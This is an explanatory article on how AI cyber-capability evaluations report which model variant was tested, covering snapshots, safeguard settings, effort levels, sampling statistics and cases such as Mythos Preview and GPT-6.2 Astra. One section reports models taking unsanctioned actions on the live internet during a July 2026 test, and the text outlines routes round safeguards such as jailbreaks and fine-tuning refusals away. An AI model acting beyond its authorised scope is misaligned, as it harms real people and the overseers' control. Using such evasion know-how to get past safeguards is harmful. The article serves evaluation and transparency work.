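# Reporting which model variant was tested in AI cyber evaluations

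## How AI models are tested for hacking ability, and what a model name leaves open

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The evaluator gives a language model a target, a goal and some tools, usually including a command line for running programs, then leaves it to work towards the goal. Developers use the results to decide how to release a model and to whom, and governments use them to judge how much harm the model could do if misused.

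Evaluators usually publish a result under a product name, such as Claude Mythos 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer can run quite different systems under the same name. A *model variant* is one specific configuration of a named model. Each score comes from one variant, whether or not the evaluator reports which.

### The tests, and who runs them

The simplest format is the *capture-the-flag task*, a self-contained hacking exercise that a model solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Scoring takes no judgement because it only checks whether the string matches. The tasks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), range from technical non-expert to expert level.

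A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which a model must chain many attack steps. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", an imitation company network with a 32-step path from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It has four subnets and about 20 machines, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Skill at single tasks does not guarantee success on a range. Models commonly do well at separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching operation or recover from their own errors, as the private testing lab Irregular explains in *CyScenarioBench*.

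ExploitBench, an exploit benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and requires it to turn that flaw into a working attack. The model earns partial credit for partial progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists 16 flags, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Irregular also has a suite with no planted flaws. For *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the lab tested the model on current off-the-shelf software and hardware.

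Language models rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so evaluators repeat each test, commonly five or ten times. They publish a count of complete successes, an average number of steps, or the number of tasks the model solved at least once. These figures can be very different for the same model. For example, a model with a 20% chance of finishing a task on each independent attempt has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finishing it at least once in ten attempts.

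The result of ten attempts also depends a lot on luck. After 6 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to publish the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They expect the standard to extend fairly easily to cybersecurity.

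Developers report a model's tests and safeguards in a *system card*, which some call a model card. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outside evaluators for others. Government evaluators include Britain's AISI and a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has renamed the American centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its current page is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Tests it published under the old name keep the old initials. Irregular, a private evaluator, works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

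Unless a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer decides which versions outsiders can test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* and found that independent evaluators worked mainly with the public versions of models. That has changed, at least for governments. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI tests models both before and after release. Readers can therefore no longer assume that an outside test used the public version.

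### What one model name can cover

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. A *snapshot*, which some evaluators call a "checkpoint", is the fixed set of weights saved at one moment. Developers save many snapshots. Anthropic takes them at various points in training and reports results for the final ones unless it says otherwise in the model's card. An outside evaluator who starts work weeks before release may have to test an earlier one.

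Training can also continue after a model's name is public. AISI has pointed out that later iterations of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the most advanced models can do, even without a new model release. Customers may not notice a change in version, because many reach a model through an *alias*, a model name in a programming interface that can point to different snapshots over time. A program that requests the same alias in March and in June may get different weights. To rule out this confusion, McCaslin and colleagues want reports to identify the version tested and state whether it was identical to the one the developer released. Their sample answer, for an invented system, gives each version a date and a time to the second.

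*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from helping with attacks: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. They work in different places, and a developer can remove one and leave the others.

Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so the model's tendency to decline harmful requests stays with the snapshot wherever it runs. To measure ability without refusals, a developer can prepare a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions but given no training to refuse harmful ones. The developer often has to build this model on purpose because, as Bowen and colleagues note, developers may train for refusal and for other goals at the same time, which leaves no nearly finished snapshot from before refusal training. The helpful-only model then has different weights from the released model, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that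 fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards sometimes makes it perform worse.

Anthropic screens cyber requests to Fable 5.1 in two stages, using filters that are separate from the model's weights. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the results from both stages determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. A customer who selects Fable 5.1 can therefore get answers from Opus 4.8 on the kind of requests that make up a cyber test.

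Because filters are separate from the weights, the developer can also relax the filters for some customers and keep them for everyone else. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted people and organisations. This means that, besides several variants sharing one name, one set of weights can have two names. The *deployed model* is the variant that customers reach, with the safeguards and settings in force for them, so in this case it depends on the customer.

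A *safeguards-off test* has some or all safeguards disabled, and the term is unclear unless the evaluator lists which ones. For example, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable. Mythos still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, which suggests that its refusal training was in place and that "no safeguards" refers to the filters. The helpful-only version is a separate variant.

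Even when the weights and safeguards are fixed, testers still have to choose the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 models, had five levels, from low to max, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*. The highest level does not always give the best score, and even the developer can misreport which level produced a result. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for those two models two days after publication, because the card had attributed Fable 5's best score on one non-cyber benchmark to max effort when it came from high effort.

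The *token budget* is a related but separate limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process and produce in one test attempt. Effort affects how much the model thinks at each step, while the budget caps the whole attempt, including everything the model reads back from its tools. The budget is part of the test, not the variant, but nobody can interpret a score without it. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its ranges, and it expected scores on the ranges to keep rising beyond that limit.

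Finally, there may be a *cyber-specific version*, which has been trained further to refuse fewer security tasks, perform better on them, or both. If it shares most of its name with the general model, readers can easily attribute its score to the general model.

A model with two snapshots, three safeguard settings and five effort levels has 30 variants under one name, not counting any versions trained specifically for cyber tasks.

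### Two questions that need different variants

An evaluator may want to find out the most a model can do, or what a given user can get from the deployed model. These aims require different set-ups, but the published scores look the same because both are given as a percentage or a count.

Refusals make it harder to measure the most a model can do. Tasks the model declines count as failures, so the score no longer separates lack of skill from unwillingness to help. The evaluator therefore wants as few safeguards as possible, a generous token budget, and whichever effort level works best. Bowen and colleagues treat this kind of test as an estimate of the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access. They list several ways an adversary might come close to that access, such as finding a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), using a developer's fine-tuning service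 to train the refusals away, or stealing the weights. An attacker doesn't need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, since anyone can download them. Even a test without any safeguards only approximates the worst case, since better prompting or better software around the model might improve its performance.

To find out what a given user can get from a deployed model, the evaluator has to leave the filters on and use settings that this user really has. The result depends on the user as well as the model, because a member of the public on Fable 5.1 meets filters that a vetted Mythos customer may not. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches, which is different from giving the model free instructions. A fair test also has to include attempts to get round the safeguards, because some users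 will try and a single refusal proves little. Since people keep inventing jailbreaks, Bowen and colleagues regard any result with safeguards on as a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause.

Evaluators sometimes warn readers not to confuse a model tested without safeguards with the version released to the public. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in deployment, and cautioned that the result does not directly assess how the safeguarded model could be misused. In the joint test of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI switched off system-level safeguards on the closed American models used for comparison, and NIST added that the public versions keep them on. Anthropic reported cyber results for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off because it considers the underlying model's ability most important to its risk assessment. That seems the right choice for a risk assessment,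 but the results are much less useful to someone who wants to know what a Fable subscription will do.

A single test comes close to answering both questions when a model does badly with no safeguards, high effort and a large budget, because the same weights are unlikely to do better with filters added. A low score with safeguards on doesn't show that the model is weak, since a strong model may have refused. Bowen and colleagues would still test the safeguards of a weak model, because the developer will probably rely on similar ones for later, more capable models.

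### One invented result

Suppose that a developer announces: "Model X completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts." Someone who knows the range can tell roughly how hard the task was, and can work out how much of the figure might be luck. As for which Model X the evaluator tested, the reader still does not know:

- which snapshot it was, whether the developer trained the model further afterwards, and, for customers who use an alias, which snapshot that alias points to today;
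- whether the weights included refusal training or came from a helpful-only model;
- which filters were running, and, if they were on, whether a fallback model did part of the work;
- whose access the test reproduced, an ordinary subscriber's, a vetted security firm's, or one that no customer has;
- the reasoning effort, and whether customers can select the same level;
- the token budget, and so whether the four failures were dead ends or the model simply ran out of tokens;
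- whether this was the general model or a cyber-specific version of it;
- whether the evaluator wanted to know the most that Model X can do or what somebody could get from it in practice.

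## Which snapshot was tested

AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and new results in May. Both reports used the same model name, but AISI had tested a different snapshot for each. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and released it only to selected partners. In the April results, it became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step range that imitates a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that imitates an industrial control system. In the May results, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

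### The two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview

In April, AISI gave only the model's name and announcement date without identifying the snapshot, so most readers would have assumed that the results described the model Anthropic had just released. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that the April figures came from pre-deployment testing and that the institute had since received a newer snapshot.

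A reader who also had Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview could have worked this out in April. Anthropic wrote that external testers had tried "an early snapshot" on cyber ranges, capture-the-flag tasks and attempts to break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment where a model is tested. Anthropic did not name the testers, but the results look like AISI's. The model was the first to finish a simulated attack on a company network, and it could not finish a range built around industrial equipment. Anthropic ran its own cyber tests on the final snapshot, so the card's cyber chapter combines results from two snapshots, and only a short phrase near the end distinguishes them.

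The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers can use them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an "early" version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version. Partners received the April version on 7 April, and AISI's May results are for the same version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* also reported that partners had received the newer snapshot.

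The "newer" snapshot was new to AISI, but the partners had had it since launch day. AISI's April report, published after launch, described a weaker model than the one the partners were using.

The gap arose because Anthropic kept training the model after first giving its own staff an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. All the severe incidents of reckless behaviour that Anthropic describes in the card involved earlier versions, from before some of its most effective training interventions. Those interventions concerned the model's conduct, and Anthropic does not explain what raised the hacking scores. But evidently a model can change a good deal in its last weeks of training, when outside evaluators have to do their work.

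Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update of 22 May, cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges. That was true of the partners' version, but the update does not mention the earlier snapshot. Anyone who compared it with AISI's April report would have found opposite results on Cooling Tower for what looked like one model.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5

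OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April, between AISI's two Mythos reports. AISI also tested GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview. On expert capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3, and both averaged about 22 of the 32 steps. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos, since anyone could already use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT.

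AISI said the gap on expert tasks was within its margin of error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an earlier AISI result for GPT-5.5 on expert tasks, 66.7% plus or minus 15.9 percentage points, which suggests how wide that margin is. It also reports that the model solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Both percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks attempted five times each, with 70 successes in 105 attempts and 19 tasks solved at least once. If AISI used the same set for the later comparison, the scores of 71.4% and 68.6% correspond to 75 and 72 successes, a difference far too small to rank the models.

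The margin of error is wider than the about 9 points it would be if all 105 attempts were independent. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts, and there were only 21 tasks.

It is also unclear which GPT-5.5 snapshot AISI tested. CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* quotes AISI as saying its results came from "an early checkpoint". OpenAI wrote that AISI had received a "representative launch checkpoint" and a second one that refused less. These descriptions could refer to the same weights, since a snapshot can be earlier than the final one and still close to it, but "early" suggests a bigger difference from the final model than "representative" does.

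GPT-5.5's record on The Last Ones also changed. OpenAI's card reports 1 completion in 10 attempts, AISI's comparison reports 2, and AISI's May post reports 3. AISI gave no reason for the last change. It may have tested another snapshot, repeated some attempts or scored them differently. Chance alone could also explain the difference, since two equally able models given ten attempts each would differ by at least as much as 1 and 3 completions more than half the time. Mythos Preview's expert score also fell, from 73% in the April report to 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5.

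Epoch AI argued in June that the apparent tie came partly from the choice of snapshot. Some of the benchmark results were for the early Mythos Preview, which performed very close to GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's view, people who called the two models equal may have been right about that version, but the partners did not have it.

### What ten attempts can settle

The obvious evidence that the April version was stronger is the rise from 3 completions to 6 on The Last Ones. It is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the two snapshots were equally able. Together they made 20 attempts and had 9 successes, and chance alone decided which snapshot got them. Fisher's exact test counts the ways in which this could happen. The probability of a split of exactly 3 and 6, with the newer snapshot ahead, is

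C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the more lopsided splits in the same direction brings this to about 0.185. Counting equally uneven splits in favour of the older snapshot doubles it, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. In other words, two equally able snapshots would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

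Cooling Tower gives slightly stronger evidence of a difference, with a two-sided p of about 0.21 for the rise from 0 completions in 10 attempts to 3 in 10. A joint test of the ranges holds the total number of successes on each range fixed and calculates how often the newer snapshot would get at least 9 of the 12 if the two snapshots were equally capable. This gives a two-sided p of about 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The joint test also assumes that all the attempts were independent.

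None of this shows that the snapshots were equal, because ten attempts are too few to detect even quite large differences. If the snapshots' true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need more than 40 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so running that many would take a lot of compute.

An easier improvement is to measure how far failed attempts got. An attempt that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 5 both count as failures, although the first is much closer to a full takeover. The average number of steps completed reflects this difference, and AISI plots it for The Last Ones. For Cooling Tower, AISI published only the number of completions by the newer snapshot, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out of its analysis.

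### What the other benchmarks add

To get around the small samples, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, which puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. It then fitted a linear trend to scores since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of the trend each model was. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

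The intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves the size of the lead somewhat uncertain. But much of the lead comes from tests that are large or hard enough to separate strong models, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitBench tests attacks on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws in that engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and the model has to turn a described flaw into an attack that runs code of its choice, with the standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview ranked first on both. Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks, though that doesn't by itself make the scores wrong.

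Older tests could not have shown the difference. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, in each of ten attempts. It also succeeded every time on AISI's six longest single tasks, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its token cap. When two models both score near the maximum, equal scores are poor evidence of equal ability. Epoch AI counts this as a second reason why people thought the models were equally capable.

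Mythos Preview's lead is also smaller on some tests than on others. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires long chains of attack steps, it succeeded in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 26%. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that results from different developers were comparable. The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview independently and found that its odds of success in detecting vulnerabilities were nearly 11 to 1, against roughly 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, or success rates of about 92% and 88%. The Decoder also reported XBOW's view that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often works as well or better, at a lower cost. The strongest evidence for Mythos Preview's lead is in writing exploits. Epoch AI found it much less clear how far the model was ahead at discovering flaws.

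Most of these results compare the April version of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. There is much less evidence about the early version, mainly AISI's April results and a Microsoft benchmark of defensive work, so the gap between the two snapshots is harder to measure. If the early version was level with GPT-5.5, it was about 3 months ahead of trend, and the later training added the equivalent of roughly 4 months of ordinary progress. The 4-month estimate is rough because it depends on two uncertain figures from Epoch AI. I am much more confident that the newer snapshot is stronger than I am about the size of the gap, because AISI found it stronger on both ranges and it also scored higher on the broader index.

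### An earlier case: OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had a similar problem in December 2024 with o1, an early reasoning model. In some of the tests in its system card, o1 did worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee's explanation that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier snapshot, which followed instructions less well than the released model. The card presented the results, including a low risk rating for cybersecurity, as o1's. thezvi thought that properly testing the released model might have raised some of the ratings.

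OpenAI is now more explicit about which snapshots were tested. In the GPT-5.5 card, it warned that scores for its older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. It also disclosed that SecureBio had run its biological tests on snapshots slightly different from the deployed model and planned to repeat them. These notes help readers see when a score may be out of date, but they still cannot always match a tested snapshot to the deployed model.

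### Reporting the best of several snapshots

One way to avoid underestimating a model is to test several snapshots and keep the highest score. Anthropic described this practice in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which predates Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested several snapshots that had been through safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on cyber tests, and others on chemical and biological tests. Anthropic compiled all the scores for its capability assessment, and for many tests of dangerous capabilities it reported the score of the best-performing snapshot.

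Those scores are exceptions to Anthropic's usual practice of reporting the final snapshot, so a reader has to check each one. Anthropic's summary gives Opus 4.6 66% on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, without identifying the snapshot tested. The Mythos Preview card gives 67% for the same model, and Epoch AI used 74%, following a note in the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. A different snapshot could explain these changes, but so could a change in how Anthropic ran or scored the test.

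Taking the highest score across snapshots makes sense for a risk assessment, because the developer wants to know if any version of the model can do something dangerous, and an overestimate is usually less harmful than an underestimate. However, if one snapshot has the best cyber score and another has the best biology score, the assessment describes a combination of strengths that no single snapshot has.

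The highest score also partly reflects luck. If three equally good snapshots each have a 50% chance of completing a range on each of ten attempts, each snapshot will complete it 5 times on average, but the highest of the three scores will average about 6.32. This average is the sum of 1 − F(k)³ for k from 0 to 9, where F(k) is the chance that one snapshot gets k successes or fewer and F(k)³ is the chance that all three do.

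The chance of an impressive result rises even more. A single snapshot with a true success rate of 50% completes 7 or more of ten attempts about 17% of the time. With three such snapshots, at least one reaches 7 or more about 43% of the time. A developer who published "7 out of 10" from the best one would be reporting a real result, but a reader who took 70% as the model's success rate would overestimate it by 20 percentage points.

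If one developer reports the best of three snapshots and another tests only its final one, the first developer's model will tend to look better even when the two models are equally capable. The advantage is much larger on small tests. On a benchmark like CyberGym, with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, the best of three equally capable snapshots would gain only about one percentage point, assuming independent tasks. On a cyber range with ten attempts, it would gain 13 points.

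Developers can keep the cautious approach without reporting an inflated score. They can publish the score of every snapshot they tested, so that readers see how many there were and how much the scores differed. Or they can use the first round of attempts only to choose the strongest snapshot, then test that snapshot again and publish the second score. In the example with three equal snapshots, the winner of the first round would average 5 out of 10 in the second.

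## Whether safeguards were on, reduced or removed

In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 attempts. If a member of the public asked the same model to attack a company network, the model would probably refuse or a filter would block the request. The same weights can produce both results, and "safeguards off" can describe several different set-ups.

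### Four conditions that reports blur

A helpful-only model gives the best evidence of what the weights can do. If it succeeds, a version of the model can carry out the attack when refusal training doesn't interfere. Hardly anyone outside the developer can use that version, so a success is poor evidence of what customers could do. It is more relevant to the risk that thieves copy the weights or users fine-tune the refusals away. A failure is stronger evidence of inability than under any other condition, because the evaluator can mostly rule out refusals as the cause. It still isn't proof, since the training that produces a helpful-only model can reduce its skill.

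A refusal-trained model tested with its outside filters off has the same weights that customers use, so it can still refuse requests. AISI and CAISI seem to have tested the closed American models in this condition when comparing them with Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, the strongest of those models ran code of their choice on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. A success in this condition shows that the weights customers use can do the task and that refusal training did not prevent it, at least as the evaluator worded the request. A failure may mean that the model was unable to do the task or that it refused to try.

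Refusals can make a more capable model rank below a less capable one. If a model refuses a fraction r of attempts and succeeds in a fraction p of the rest, its score is (1 − r) × p. A model that refuses 30% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of the others therefore scores 56%, which places it below a model that never refuses and succeeds in 60%. An evaluator who counts the refusals can recover the 80% by dividing 56% by 0.7, but this assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the others. If the model mostly refused the hardest tasks, 80% is too high an estimate of its skill across the whole set.

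Repeated attempts solve only part of this problem. If the same model refuses at random, it is almost certain to complete a task at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.44¹⁰, or more than 99.9%). But if it refuses a particular task every time, all ten attempts fail, and the task looks too hard for the model.

Developers can also leave some filters running and relax the access rules for a tester. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that some tests use custom configurations with lowered safeguards, which do not show how its public models ordinarily behave. The tester might have the same permissions as a vetted security firm, or permissions that no customer has. If some customers do have the same permissions, a success shows what they could do with the model. After a failure, the evaluator has to check whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or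 was blocked by a remaining filter. If the developer uses a fallback model, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.1, a weaker model may also have done part of the work.

A success is more worrying when the model was tested in its full deployed configuration, because a customer with the same kind of account could repeat it. This doesn't apply to work the developer means to allow. For example, Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models, so a model that finds a flaw in a defensive test hasn't necessarily got past any safeguard.

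If a model fails a task in its deployed configuration, that is weak evidence about its ability, and it doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a more determined user. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past GPT-6 Astra. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried all ten would have about a 59% chance that at least one would work (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice, that person would also have to get past the filters, and repeated attempts might draw attention to the account.

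Safeguards are more likely to block a long attack than a short one, because each step gives them another chance to catch it. Suppose a filter catches only 20% of harmful steps, and each detection is independent. A 20-step attack would then escape detection about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). On a cyber range, where a model must complete many steps in a row, the deployed model could therefore do far worse than the same model with its filters off, even if the filters miss most harmful steps.

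A model may also have more than one deployed configuration. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, and says it trained GPT-6 Astra so that these limits can vary. A tester with a trusted account may therefore see fewer refusals than a new customer would, even though the weights are the same.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had built a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a weakness that the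 designers had missed.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range on every one of its 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the model before it, succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its only other run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is still somewhat uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 76% to 100%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be luck.

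Both Astra models succeeded every time, so they differed only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost an estimated $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and write or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

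The test was easier than AISI intended because an early configuration error gave the models access to internal resources that were meant to be out of reach, though neither model obtained login credentials from it. Because of this foothold, the runs are weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about what a model can do once it has some access. The network was also smaller than a typical company's, with no internet connection and no security team on duty to notice the attack. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, unless it didn't get the same foothold.

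AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition. The definition concerns ability, so disabling the safeguards was the right choice for testing the models against it.

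The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", such as in public deployment. The test condition was therefore wrong for predicting what a subscriber would get. The tested snapshot may also differ from the released one. Constantin reported that AISI had finished its runs on a pre-release version by 13 November, and that OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

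### Which safeguards AISI disabled

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is much clearer about what its result doesn't cover than about which safeguards it disabled. The abstract and the introduction to the accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both use the phrase "cyber safeguards disabled" without listing the safeguards. The phrase could mean that AISI tested the same weights customers use with OpenAI's filters off, or that it tested a version that refuses less, like the second GPT-5.5 snapshot OpenAI gave it in the spring.

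The difference affects how much work an attacker would have to do. If AISI turned off only the filters, anyone who got past OpenAI's filters would have the model that AISI tested. If AISI also removed the refusals, an attacker would also have to overcome the refusal training, which OpenAI has put a lot of effort into strengthening. The difference hardly affects the conclusion about the Astra models' ability, since both succeeded every time.

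OpenAI was more specific about an AISI test in July 2026 that went wrong. AISI had given models live internet access and disabled their "cyber classifiers", the filters that block malicious activity, then told them to attack three connected simulated networks. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. It did not think they had caused any real-world harm. The actions are evidence about the models themselves, because turning off an outside filter does not change the weights. But the rate of about 8% is not an estimate for deployed models, because with the classifiers on, OpenAI or Anthropic might have blocked the actions or stopped the whole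 exercise earlier. AISI had also not told the models how they could use the internet, and the tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the models towards unusual methods. AISI stressed that it had seen a small number of events under specific conditions, and it could not yet be certain when the models understood that they were acting in the real world.

If AISI used the same arrangement for Zero Energy, it turned off the classifiers and left the refusal training in place. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could therefore have been refusals. This seems unlikely, because GPT-6 Astra refused much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's jailbreak tests and still completed the range every time. But those tests measure how well a model resists attempts to trick it, not how it responds to a plainly worded exercise from a government tester. A count of refusals in the GPT-5.6 Sol runs would settle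 the question.

### How news reports carried the caveat

AISI put its caveat in the introduction to the blog post but not in the title. Six news reports also left the caveat out of their headlines, and they varied considerably in how early they mentioned it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) was the most careful. Its opening paragraph covers the disabled safeguards, the missing security team and the head start from the configuration error. It also notes that the test does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Constantin's report has "with safeguards off" in the summary beneath the headline and later repeats AISI's point that the results do not reflect public use.

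The EconoTimes report gives the success counts, the fastest time and the costs before stating, in the sixth of nine paragraphs, that the safeguards were off. The headline and summary omit this, though they mention that GPT-5.6 Sol failed and that an infrastructure problem stopped one run.

Three other reports do not mention safeguards in the headline or summary. The summary of *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) is about AISI's surprise that the range had not held longer. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) also omits the caveat about safeguards from its opening paragraphs, which give the 12 successes and the $50 cost. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) leads with the government's advice to businesses.

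Six reports are too few to show how the press as a whole covered the test, but they show how easily a report can omit the test condition. The $50 is the estimated cost of running a configuration that the public does not have, but someone who sees only "GPT-6.2 Astra" and "$50" could reasonably assume that subscribers can buy it.

The "five hours" in three of the headlines is also selective. It is the time of the fastest of 12 runs, and the median was almost three times as long. These headlines therefore report the model's best run, from a set-up that had fewer safeguards than the public version.

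The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), also does not mention safeguards in its title or summary. This omission matters less because the response advises organisations on defending their networks. They need to prepare for attackers who may get hold of a model without safeguards, and would be unwise to rely on OpenAI's filters.

### GLM-5.3, where attackers can have the tested model

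The usual warning that a safeguards-off test overstates what people can get applies poorly to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Z.ai had trained it to get better at finding vulnerabilities. When the company announced the model in August 2026, only selected security partners could use it, and only in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After two weeks of safety testing with those partners, Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A test in mid-August would have described capabilities that only a few vetted firms had at the time but that anyone with enough computing power could have by September, even if the weights had not changed.

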